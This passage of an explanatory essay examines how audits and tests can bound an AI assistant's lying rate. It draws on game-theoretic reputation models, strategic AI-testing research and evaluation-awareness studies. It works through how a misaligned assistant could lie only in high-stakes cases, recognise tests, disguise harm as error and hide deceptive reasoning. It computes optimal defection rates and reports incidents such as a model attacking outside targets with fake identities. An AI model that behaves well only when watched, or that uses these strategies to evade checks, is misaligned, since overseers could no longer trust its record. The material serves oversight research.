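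More elaborate statistics can hide the same assumption. Bernardo describes hierarchical models, which treat several groups as related and estimate each group's average by combining its own data with the overall average. The less data a group has, the more its estimate relies on the others. Applied to lying rates, such a model could give high-stakes cases a rate near zero without a single high-stakes check. It would do so because it treats the groups' rates as exchangeable. This means assuming that knowing a group is high-stakes gives no information about its rate, which is the assumption the owner doubts.

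### What a random draw still guarantees

The bound on the average holds even if the assistant lies selectively. Drawing 3,000 statements at random from the whole year is like shuffling all 10 million and checking the first 3,000. Any lie is as likely to land in the first 3,000 places as in any other 3,000, so the checked and unchecked statements are exchangeable whatever the assistant's motives. Shuffling also protects against factors the auditor never thought of.

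The bound also applies to a random sample of the unchecked statements. If the owner picked 1,000 of them at random, a lying rate at the bound would mean about one lie among them on average. The bound may not hold for the 1,000 high-stakes cases, because the owner picks them by the same feature that a selective liar uses to decide when to lie.

The auditor sampled only this year's statements, so the bound doesn't cover next year's. An assistant that planned to start lying on 1 January, perhaps because no lie was worth the risk before then, would have told no lies this year and would have a clean record. To extend the bound to next year, the owner needs a reason to believe that the assistant's policy will stay the same, or the auditor has to wait until next year's statements exist and sample them.

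## Speakers who tell the truth until a lie is worth it

An assistant could deliberately keep a clean record all year so that it could start lying on 1 January. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled people who behave this way. In these models, a speaker with bad motives compares what he could gain from lying now with what he could gain from lying later, when the listener has more at stake or trusts him more.

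### Building credibility and cashing it in

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. The adviser can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser with bad motives may benefit from doing this for a time, and Sobel describes when it is to his advantage to exploit the reputation he has built. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, summarise the typical result of such models: advisers build trust early and later destroy it by exploiting it.

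A small example shows how the timing works. Suppose a client relies on an adviser for two decisions, the first with $100 at stake and the second with $1,000. Each time, she needs to know whether a machine is sound, and without advice the odds are even. The adviser knows the answer and gives her a true or false report. She then chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1, where 1 means acting as if the machine is certainly sound and 0 means acting as if it is certainly faulty. If *s* is 1 for a sound machine and 0 for a faulty one, she loses

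stake × (*a* − *s*)²

Under this rule, her best choice of *a* is the probability that the machine is sound. She learns the truth after each decision. At the start, she is 90% sure that the adviser is a friend who always tells the truth. Otherwise he is an enemy who gains whatever she loses.

If the client expects an honest report on the first machine, the enemy can compare two plans:

- **Lie at once.** The client trusts him about the first machine and loses $100. She now knows that he is an enemy and ignores him, so she chooses *a* = ½ for the second machine and loses a quarter of the stake, or $250. He gains $350 in total.
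- **Wait.** He tells the truth about the first machine and gains nothing. The client is still 90% sure that he is a friend, because a friend and an enemy would both have told the truth. When he lies about the second machine, her choice is wrong by 0.9 and she loses 0.81 × $1,000, or $810.

The enemy therefore waits. If the second stake is *K* times the first and the client's initial trust is *h* (above one half), waiting is the better plan when

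*K*(*h*² − ¼) ≥ 1

With *h* = 0.9, this holds whenever the second stake is at least 1.8 times the first.

If the second decision is worth only $150, waiting earns $121.50 and lying at once earns $137.50, so the enemy won't always wait. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its plan, he lies about the first machine 35% of the time. An honest first report is therefore weak evidence of friendship, raising the client's trust from 90% to about 93%. If the second decision were worth much more, the enemy would always tell the truth first, and the client would learn nothing from the same report.

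The client is still right to listen. With $1,000 at stake, she loses an average of $90 by following the advice at 90% trust, compared with $250 by guessing. The enemy's honest report about the first machine also saves her the $25 that a guess would have cost. Sobel sees this kind of reputation as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But the client comes out ahead only on average, and an owner who can't afford a single $810 loss needs some other protection.

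### Why a longer record may add nothing

Sobel's argument belongs to a wider theory of reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a monopolist that faces possible competitors in one market after another. Starting a price war costs the monopolist more than accepting a competitor. If everyone knew this, the monopolist would accept the last competitor, since there would be no one left to deter. It would then have no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first market.

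The result changes if competitors think there is even a 10% chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars. An ordinary monopolist then gains by imitating one that does, because each fight keeps later competitors away. With the payoffs in one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, it would certainly fight any competitor until only four markets remained, which means the first 16 markets in a series of 20 and the first 996 in a series of 1,000. Both kinds of monopolist would fight in those markets, so competitors who saw 996 fights would still put the chance at 10%.

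A quiet record is more informative when the temptation is the same in every round. Bils and colleagues model a spy who may secretly be reading a target's messages. If a spy who could read them never used the information, the target would communicate openly, and the spy would then gain by using it. In equilibrium, the spy uses the information with some probability in every round, so every quiet round makes the target less suspicious. If the target starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the spy is listening, and the loss from each misleading message is a tenth of the worst loss the spy can cause, one quiet round lowers that probability to below 45%. Quiet rounds don't rule out a spy who is listening and waiting to act.

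The owner's case is closer to the $1,000 decision than to the spy's equal rounds. If the assistant is a planner, it has little reason to risk its reputation by lying in an ordinary statement when a lie in a high-stakes case would gain it thousands of times as much.

### An experiment with one important round

People use this tactic when an experiment makes it profitable. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had senders and receivers play 20 rounds of a game much like the one with the machines. The fifth round counted five or ten times as much as any other. They matched each receiver with either a computer that always told the truth or a human who gained when the receiver made wrong decisions. After every round, the receiver learned whether the message had been true.

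Across several versions of the game, human senders told the truth until the important round and then lied in it roughly 25% of the time. This strategy earned them more than the others Ettinger and Jehiel observed. Most receivers who had seen no lies were not cautious in the important round.

In the main version, 28% of human senders used the tactic, about twice the 14% that standard theory predicts for perfectly rational players. One reason it worked is that many receivers seem to have treated human senders as if they lied at random. The experimenters had told them that human senders lied in half of all rounds on average, and that 20% of senders were computers. If a receiver assumes that a human has a 50% chance of lying in every round, four true messages in a row raise the probability of facing a computer from 20% to 80%, because a human would send four true messages only 1 time in 16. The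 receiver then puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 10%.

Ettinger and Jehiel can account for the results with a model in which a quarter of players reason strategically and the rest reason in this simpler way. In that model, the probability of a lie in the fifth round after four true messages is 50%. Receivers had the right average lying rate for humans, but they mistakenly applied it to every round.

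Their mistake resembles using the auditor's bound of 1 in 1,000 for a high-stakes case. The experiment is weaker evidence about how many real advisers would behave this way, because its human senders knew they were paid to mislead and may have been less reluctant to lie than they would be outside a laboratory.

### How honest errors protect a liar

In models like Sobel's, the client learns the truth after every decision, so an enemy can exploit her trust only once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to speakers whose own information is unreliable. For example, someone with private information about an asset can move its price with a misleading announcement. Because honest speakers are sometimes wrong, the public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without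 ever being fully found out".

Suppose an honest analyst's forecasts are wrong 20% of the time. An opportunist with equally good information announces the opposite of what he believes in 1 forecast out of 10. He is wrong with probability

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Each wrong forecast multiplies the odds that he is an opportunist by 0.26/0.20 = 1.3, and each correct one multiplies them by 0.74/0.80 = 0.925. If investors initially put the probability at 10%, one wrong forecast raises it only to about 13%. They would need roughly 420 forecasts to reach 90%, and by then he would have told about 42 lies. He could delay detection further by staying honest whenever their suspicion rose.

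Honest mistakes can also hide a single large lie. Suppose investors suspect that an opportunist would lie about the largest deal of the year. If a forecaster's prediction for that deal turns out wrong, the odds that he is an opportunist rise fourfold, from 1:9 to 4:9. That is a probability of 31%, so he was still more likely honest and mistaken.

An auditor can distinguish lies from honest mistakes much better by comparing the assistant's statements with what it knew than by checking only whether they turned out to be true. If nobody can easily verify truthfulness, Benabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed. These restrictions don't depend on identifying the liar because they take away the profit from lying. Similarly, the owner could prevent the assistant from both reporting that a payment is safe and deciding where the money goes.

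### Starting with small stakes

People often start with small decisions when dealing with an untested partner and gradually move to larger ones. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show when this is best for both sides. In their model, an adviser knows the facts and wants a decision that fits them, but the decision-maker who receives the advice may secretly prefer a different one. For example, a financial adviser may not know an investor's true preferences. If the adviser learns that the decision-maker is biased, he stops giving useful information.

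A biased decision-maker then has a reason to act against her own preference early on, because she wants good advice later. Let *b* be the size of her bias and δ the share of the total stakes that the two leave for the second of two decisions. Acting unbiased in the first decision costs her (1 − δ)*b*². Revealing her bias costs her the advice in the second, which is worth δ/4. These costs are equal when

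δ = 4*b*²/(1 + 4*b*²)

With *b* = 1, 20% of the stakes go into the first decision and 80% into the second. With *b* = 2, the shares are about 6% and 94%. The stakes therefore start smaller and grow faster when the possible bias is larger.

Starting small doesn't identify everyone with a hidden bias. Suppose that 60 out of 100 decision-makers are biased and *b* = 1. In the equilibrium that Atakan and colleagues derive, 20 of the 60 reveal themselves in the first decision. The other 40 imitate the 40 unbiased decision-makers, so half of the 80 who remain unidentified are biased. The 40 biased ones then follow their own preference in the second decision, which carries 80% of the stakes. Neither side would prefer an arrangement that exposed every biased decision-maker at the start, because no advice can be given once the bias is known.

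Part of this applies to a speaker with a hidden motive. If the assistant values the larger responsibilities that come later, raising its payment limit in steps gives it a reason to report honestly at each step before the last. That reason disappears at the final limit, because the assistant has no further increase to lose.

Other parts of the model don't carry over. Atakan and colleagues assume that after every decision, each side sees what the other did, but the owner checks only a small sample. They also assume that a side is worse off if it loses the other's cooperation, but an AI system may not care whether anyone keeps using it.

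### An evaluation game with five versions

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) apply game theory to AI testing in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and plans to use it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one would prefer to *defect* in real use by writing code with a security flaw. If it also presents the code as secure, it is lying. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and deploys it only if no test reveals a defection.

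What a clean test shows depends on what the misaligned assistant can do:

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Defections in 10,000 uses if it passes | Company's suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Recognises 1% of real uses, and no tests | 100% | 100 | 50% |
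| Can disguise harm as honest error | 100% | 10,000, all disguised | 50% |

The 1% in the fourth row is illustrative. The last row assumes that disguised harm is worth at least a thousandth as much to the assistant as an open defection.

An assistant that defects independently in a fixed 1% of cases has a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of passing all 1,000 tests. After a clean result, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naive safety case, because it assumes the assistant lies at random, at the same rate whether or not it is being tested.

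If the assistant can always distinguish tests from real use and cares only about what happens in real use, it will comply in every test but defect in real use, so more tests of the same kind leave the suspicion at 50%. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them, because HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after a software update.

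Even in this version, the tests show what the assistant can do. A company worried only about incompetence learns from 1,000 secure programs that the assistant can write secure code.

**Indistinguishable tests.** Suppose that the company makes its tests so realistic that the assistant can't tell them from real use, and the assistant has no memory of earlier cases. It must then choose one defection rate *p* for both. It gains 1 from each defection in use and nothing from complying or from not being deployed. Its expected gain is

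(1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000*p*

where the first factor is the chance of passing. A higher *p* means more defections after deployment but a smaller chance of getting there. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 0

so the best rate is *p* = 1/1,001. The comparison with other rates looks like this:

| Defection rate | Chance of passing | Defections if deployed | Expected defections |
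|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The tests catch the misaligned assistant 63% of the time, and they push it to defect rarely enough that it does limited damage if it passes. But the number of later uses doesn't affect the assistant's best defection rate. With 10 million uses instead of 10,000, it would choose the same rate and defect about 10,000 times.

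Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the formula that enough testing could make the harm as small as the company likes. They say this conclusion fails if the assistant can sometimes recognise real use or cause harm that nobody detects.

It can also fail if the assistant recognises high-stakes cases. Suppose the owner in the running example keeps the assistant for another year only if 3,000 random checks find no lie. The assistant doesn't know which statements the auditor will check, but it can tell which are high-stakes and gains only from lying in those. If it lies in half of them, it has an 86% chance of being kept and telling 500 useful lies the next year, an expected 430. If it lies in all 1,000, its chance of being kept falls only to 74%, and the expected number of useful lies rises to about 740. Hiding the checks doesn't deter it, because so few of them involve a high-stakes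 case. It would begin to hold back only if the auditor checked more than about 10,000 random statements.

Three of the researchers had earlier introduced a version in which cases usually give no evidence of whether they are tests, but occasionally the evidence is conclusive. For example, a real request might mention an event that happened after the tests ended. A misaligned assistant always complies in cases that are clearly tests and always defects in cases that clearly aren't. The difficult choice is whether to comply or defect in cases without evidence.

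Suppose that a share *Q* of real uses contains such a sign and tests never do. If the assistant also defects with probability *r* in the other cases, its expected gain is proportional to

(1 − *r*)^*N* × [*Q* + (1 − *Q*)*r*]

where *N* is the number of tests. Raising *r* slightly above zero increases the second factor at a rate of 1 − *Q* but costs *NQ* through the greater chance of failing. The assistant therefore does best to wait for a clear sign whenever *Q* is at least 1/(*N* + 1). With 1,000 tests, this means that about 1 real use in 1,000 has to give itself away.

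Suppose defecting is worth it for a misaligned assistant in 1% of 10,000 uses. The assistant passes every test and later defects 100 times, and it would pass even if there were a million tests. The tests still deter it from defecting in the other 9,900 uses, but they give the company testing it no information about whether it is misaligned.

The opposite case arises when most tests look artificial and real uses don't. If 999 out of 1,000 tests look artificial, a case with no sign of being a test is probably real, and the assistant's best policy is to defect in almost all such cases. About one of the company's 1,000 tests could then catch it. The assistant still has a 37% chance of passing, but it now defects in nearly all of the 10,000 real uses instead of ten. Adding tests does help here, because some of the new ones will look real.

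**Harm that looks like error.** Kovařík and colleagues give the assistant a third option, called *pretend*. An assistant that pretends does whatever harm it can without any risk of detection, and evaluators can't distinguish the result from compliance. A misaligned assistant that can pretend has no reason to comply, so it either pretends or defects openly. With 1,000 tests, it never defects openly if pretending is worth at least 1/1,001 as much to it as open defection. If each disguised flaw is worth 1% of an open defection, 10,000 of them are worth as much to it as 100 open defections.

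An aligned coding assistant also makes mistakes, so a company that rejected every system with a security flaw might have nothing to deploy. Once the company tolerates honest errors, a misaligned assistant can pass off some of its harm as error, which is the kind of cover that Benabou and Laroque describe. An auditor who excludes apparent errors from an honesty rate therefore needs good evidence that they were honest.

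### How much depends on the assumptions

The 37% chance of passing and the ten defections depend on a very specific assumption about what the assistant wants. The more general formula lets it gain *u* from each use in which it complies, compared with 1 from each defection:

*p* = 1 − [1/(1 − *u*)] × (1,000/1,001)

If *u* is zero, the formula gives a best defection rate of 1 in 1,001. If *u* is 0.001, it gives a rate just below zero, so the best rate is zero. An assistant that gets even a thousandth as much from an honest use as from a defection would never defect, because each defection risks all 10,000 uses. If *u* is −0.001, meaning the assistant slightly dislikes complying, the best rate doubles to about 1 in 500 and the chance of passing falls to 14%. If it dislikes complying as much as it likes defecting, it would rather not be deployed than be deployed and comply most of the time, so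 it defects about half the time and practically never passes.

Nobody can measure an AI system's preferences to a thousandth of a unit, so the exact numbers aren't forecasts. The results for recognisable tests depend less on exact values, because an assistant that prefers to defect in real use and always knows when it is being tested will pass any number of tests, whether that preference is strong or slight.

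The models also include no cost for lying itself. A fixed cost, like Ann's $500, would raise the stakes at which a speaker finds a lie worthwhile, but it wouldn't rule out lying.

A dislike of lying may also change how people deceive. *Deceptive Communication*, a working paper on sender-receiver experiments, reports that senders prefer to deceive by evading the truth rather than lying directly, especially when they can tell part of the truth. An adviser with that preference might truthfully report that a machine passed its last inspection but omit that the inspection was five years ago. This omission is not a lie by the definition used here, so his record would still contain no lies even after he had profited from the deception.

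Another assumption is that a single goal connects all the cases. A human adviser who gives up $100 today collects the $810 himself. A copy of an AI assistant that answers one customer honestly may never face a high-stakes case, so it gains from the plan only if it cares about what other copies do or training has given all copies the same policy. If its honesty instead depends on habits that vary with wording and topic, some lies should appear in ordinary statements, where an auditor could find them.

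Finally, the evaluation game assumes that nobody checks the assistant after deployment. In practice, an assistant that defected in all 10,000 uses would probably be noticed long before the last one. Detection helps less against a lie that does irreversible harm the first time.

### Strategic behaviour without planning

An AI system may not be the kind of planner these models describe. It might have no lasting goals, or be too unreliable to keep up a deception over thousands of cases. In August 2025, Kovařík and colleagues considered AI systems' scores on tests of how aware they are of their own situation "not particularly impressive", though they expected the scores to improve.

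Kovařík and colleagues reply that a system only needs to behave *as if* it were planning. The Volkswagen software had no desires and didn't understand what an emissions test was for. Some weeds evolved to resemble crops, without any reasoning, because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to remove those that copied themselves too quickly, so they measured the rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

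Training can create similar pressure. In one example, developers used human judgements to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, and it learned to position itself so that it only looked to evaluators as if it were grasping the object. In another, developers penalised an OpenAI reasoning model for showing deceptive reasoning, and it eventually learned to hide that reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

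This reply shows that selective lying doesn't require a plan, but selection still needs something to act on. Fast copying spread among the digital organisms because it was an advantage outside the test episodes. Similarly, graders who verified only the easy reports of finished work could teach an assistant to be honest in those reports and to claim success in the others. Training puts no such pressure on behavior in the kinds of cases it never includes.

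## Whether AI systems can tell a check from a real case

The auditor drew her 3,000 statements from the assistant's ordinary work, where real people were waiting for the answers, but almost none of the statements were high-stakes cases. For more evidence about such cases, an owner could stage them, for instance by giving the assistant 299 invented steam lines and checking what it reports about each. If it lies about none of them, the upper bound on its rate of lying about invented steam lines is 1%. That bound applies to real steam lines only if the assistant treats real and invented ones alike. The misaligned assistant in the evaluation game recognised every test and behaved differently in real cases.

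Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. They count how often a model states that it is being tested, ask it to sort records of tests from records of real use, or measure how much its behaviour changes depending on whether it believes it is being tested. Only the change in behaviour bears directly on an honesty rate, because a model could recognise every test and still answer as it would in real use.

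### How often models mention a test

A monitor measures stated awareness by flagging remarks in the model's chain of thought about being in a test. OpenAI reports these measurements for GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's deception tests and in replayed Codex tasks. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in a safety test and in similar real situations. The figures cited here from that study come from a press account, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

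| Setting | Share of cases in which the model voiced awareness |
|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% at very high reasoning effort, 50.6% at maximum |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 | 27.7% at very high effort |
| Replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Replayed Codex tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Original Codex traffic, several models | 0.76% |
| Hsu and Arnesen's safety test, six models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
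| Hsu and Arnesen's comparable real use, same models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The rate depends on the test at least as much as on the model. Astra mentioned a test about five times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in replayed Codex tasks. The cases in the last row came from real work, so they also show that models often mistake real work for a test.

Newer models seem to mention tests more. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a November 2026 summary in which OpenAI reported that signs of evaluation awareness were more common in this model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also omitted known obstacles from its work reports more often, so greater awareness didn't make those reports look more honest.

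Stated awareness can undercount how often a model recognises a test, because a model can notice one without writing that down. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own chain of thought, so it is harder to interpret when Astra doesn't mention a test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic similarly concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

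Different measurements can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested was higher than that of recent models, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### How well models sort tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether language models could distinguish tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) builds on their design and reuses four of their five direct questions. It drops the fifth because that question assumes a real user is always a person, which is wrong for a model that sorts email automatically.

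The procedure takes a transcript, adds a closed question about whether it came from a test or from real use, and records the answer as 1 for a test and 0 for real use. *EvalDetectBench* has 20 such questions. A transcript's score is the average of the answers, so 14 answers of "test" give 0.7.

The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), two model judges reached 0.942 on labelled transcripts. At the chosen cut-off, they correctly classified 90.0% of the tests and 91.8% of the real conversations. These two percentages are probably slightly too high, because the cut-off was tuned on the same transcripts.

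But the judges gave real conversations an average score of 0.807, compared with 0.966 for tests. They ranked the transcripts well but rated most of the real ones as likely tests. A model with the same bias might classify nearly every transcript as a test, so its answer about any single one would mean little.

Tests are harder to pick out when they are rare. Suppose the owner hides 3,000 staged cases among the assistant's 10 million, and the assistant sorts as accurately as those judges. It would flag 2,700 of the staged cases and about 820,000 real ones as tests, so only 1 flag in 300 would be correct. An assistant that was honest whenever it suspected a test would also be honest in 8% of its real work. It would mistake the other 300 staged cases for real ones, and any lies it told in them could expose it.

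These scores measure how well a model can tell a check from a real case when someone asks it to. During a task, nobody asks, and the model has access only to what has happened so far.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for the distinction inside the model instead. In each of six open-weight models, a simple probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the model's internal activity reflects the difference, but not that the model uses it. The probe could also be picking up some other difference between the prompt sets, such as their topics.

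### Whether behaviour changes

In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by models that carry out tasks on their own, Anthropic split its results by whether the model stated that the scenario was real. The owner needs this comparison, but the model's own statement determines which group a case falls into. If extreme scenarios are both less believable and more likely to provoke misbehaviour, the split mixes the effect of the model's belief with the effect of the scenario. Researchers can avoid this by setting the belief themselves, for instance by telling the model at random that a case is or isn't a test.

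Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test and at similar moments in anonymised Codex logs. In the test, a model is partway through a work task when it meets a restriction, such as an access-denied error, and it fails if it looks for a way around the restriction. All six models did worse in the test than in the logs. Infobae gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

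The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attacker's trick.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling the model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised success substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered success, so a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its behaviour.

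This finding reassures the owner only if models also lie more in tests than in real use. The tests would then give an upper bound that is too high, which is a safe error. But the study examined working around a restriction, which isn't lying. It also covered six models, and its test situations approximately matched the real ones.

An Anthropic experiment found an effect in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests unrelated to hacking or grading, but it misbehaved on such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was visible. An auditor who announced her tests could therefore have found far more misbehaviour than users would.

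Other evidence points towards models behaving better under observation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing analyses of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. In an example from thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model rejected a plan to hijack a compiler because the plan would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason would not apply in a case that no researcher would ever see. The same commentary describes Argon's evaluation awareness as much higher than before and the evidence about the effects of that awareness as mixed.

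A model can also wrongly conclude that a real case is a test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some cases it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior.

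If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, those 60 runs are weak evidence about how it treats real targets. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted out of bounds. An assistant that mistook a real steam line for an exercise might invent a pressure reading, and the repair crew would still get hurt.

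### What recognition does to the bound

Suppose the assistant never lies in cases it takes for tests. Those checks then provide no information about how it behaves when it believes a case is real. If it takes a share *a* of *n* staged checks for tests, and all *n* are clean, the upper bound on its lying rate in cases it believes are real is about

3/[*n*(1 − *a*)]

For 3,000 staged checks, this gives:

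| Share of checks the assistant takes for tests | Checks it believes are real | Upper bound if it is always honest in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

If the assistant's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it thinks someone is checking, the bound is 0.10% in every row, even when it recognises every test. An awareness figure of 50% or 99% is therefore a problem for the bound only if there is also evidence, or a serious suspicion, that the assistant behaves better when it thinks it is being checked.

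The table also shows why undercounting matters so much. If the assistant says in half of the checks that it is being tested, the bound only doubles. But if it also recognises nearly all the others without saying so, there may be almost no evidence left.

### Tests built from real traffic

Building tests from real use is one way to make them harder for models to recognize. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations with a new model and found that it mentioned tests about as often as models do in production. The rate was much higher in traditional tests.

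Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools have to respond. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had the new model write that turn. Another language model supplied the tool responses. To check realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and replayed records and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the replayed one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that perfect realism would give.

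In these tasks, Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Flags for milder misbehaviour, which includes overstating success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

Astra mentioned being tested in the replays more than three times as often as Sol, but this stated awareness probably doesn't explain why Astra had fewer flags (34, against Sol's 73). For a rough calculation, suppose each model behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, and would otherwise have misbehaved in those cases as often as elsewhere. Correcting for this raises Astra's flags to about 38 and Sol's to about 75, so Astra still has about half as many. OpenAI also found that Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

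Recognising a test without mentioning it could explain more of the difference between Astra and Sol. For it to explain the whole difference, Astra would have to have recognised a test and behaved well in about 55% of the tasks, while Sol did so only in the 2.8% where it mentioned a test. The flag counts don't rule this out, but it would require Astra to have stayed silent about most of the tests it recognised.

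The 0.76% awareness rate in the original traffic is a poor baseline for Astra because several older models produced that traffic. OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative. It also measured *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and found almost identical rates in production and in the replays.

Real traffic can also be a narrow standard for realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Four research fellows donated about 3,000 transcripts, and the study drew 20 of them to judge realism and 50 to replay. Tests that match four people's coding sessions may still look very different from other real uses, such as a hospital's payment requests.

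OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (2026), according to Infobae, that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if it is a simulation based on real conversations. A low awareness rate for last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's.

Replays also include few high-stakes cases because the original tasks do. If 1 in 10,000 tasks were high-stakes, the 54,218 tasks would include only about five such cases, too few for a useful bound.

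### Suppressing the internal signs of awareness

Researchers can also change the model's internal activity during a test instead of changing the test itself. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises other people's research, describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found internal features related to suspicious or artificial content had grown stronger during training. Suppressing such features cut the model's stated awareness of being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised measured misalignment from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

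If the whole increase came from the model losing awareness that it was being tested, its misalignment rate without that awareness was up to 9%, despite a perfect test record. An auditor who had found no misalignment in 3,000 ordinary runs would have reported an upper bound of 0.1%. That bound would have been correct for those tests but up to 90 times too low when the model didn't recognise a test.

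But suppressing part of a model's internal activity may also damage its judgement. To separate the two effects, researchers need to suppress unrelated features to the same degree and compare the results. If misalignment rises just as much, reduced awareness of being tested wasn't the reason. The figures also cover misalignment in general, and a model can misbehave without lying about it.

Even after suppression, a model that no longer mentions tests might still recognise them in a way that the chosen features don't capture, so its measured misalignment would still be too low. The 1% to 9% is better read as a sign that the original zero was unreliable than as an estimate of what the model does in real use.

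Training against deception can also increase a model's awareness of being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that anti-scheming training, meant to stop a model from secretly pursuing its own aims, reduced scheming in OpenAI's o3 but raised the rate at which it stated such awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. This increase alone could explain very little of the reduction, because even if o3 never schemed when it mentioned a test, a rise of 2.2 percentage points would reduce its scheming by only about 2%.

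### What to look for in a report

A useful safety report compares how the model behaved in cases it believed were real and in cases it believed were tests, and gives the number of each. Suppose a developer finds six lies in 3,000 staged checks and publishes a lying rate of 0.2%. If the model believed only 300 of those checks were real cases and told all six lies in them, its lying rate in the cases it believed were real was 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.9%.

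Without that comparison, an improvement in honesty is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was markedly more honest than earlier models when working as an agent, for example in reporting flawed code, but it also mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". How much of the improvement users would notice depends on whether the model was equally honest when it didn't suspect a test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, but this overall verdict concerns severe outcomes and gives no bound on lying.

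The report should also explain how it assigned cases to the two groups. A model's silence about a test doesn't necessarily mean it believed the case was real, so the report should list those cases separately. An experiment that randomly varies whether the model believes a case is real gives stronger evidence than sorting cases by what the model said. The experiment should also check that the model's belief changed, because a model may not believe a prompt that says a case is real.

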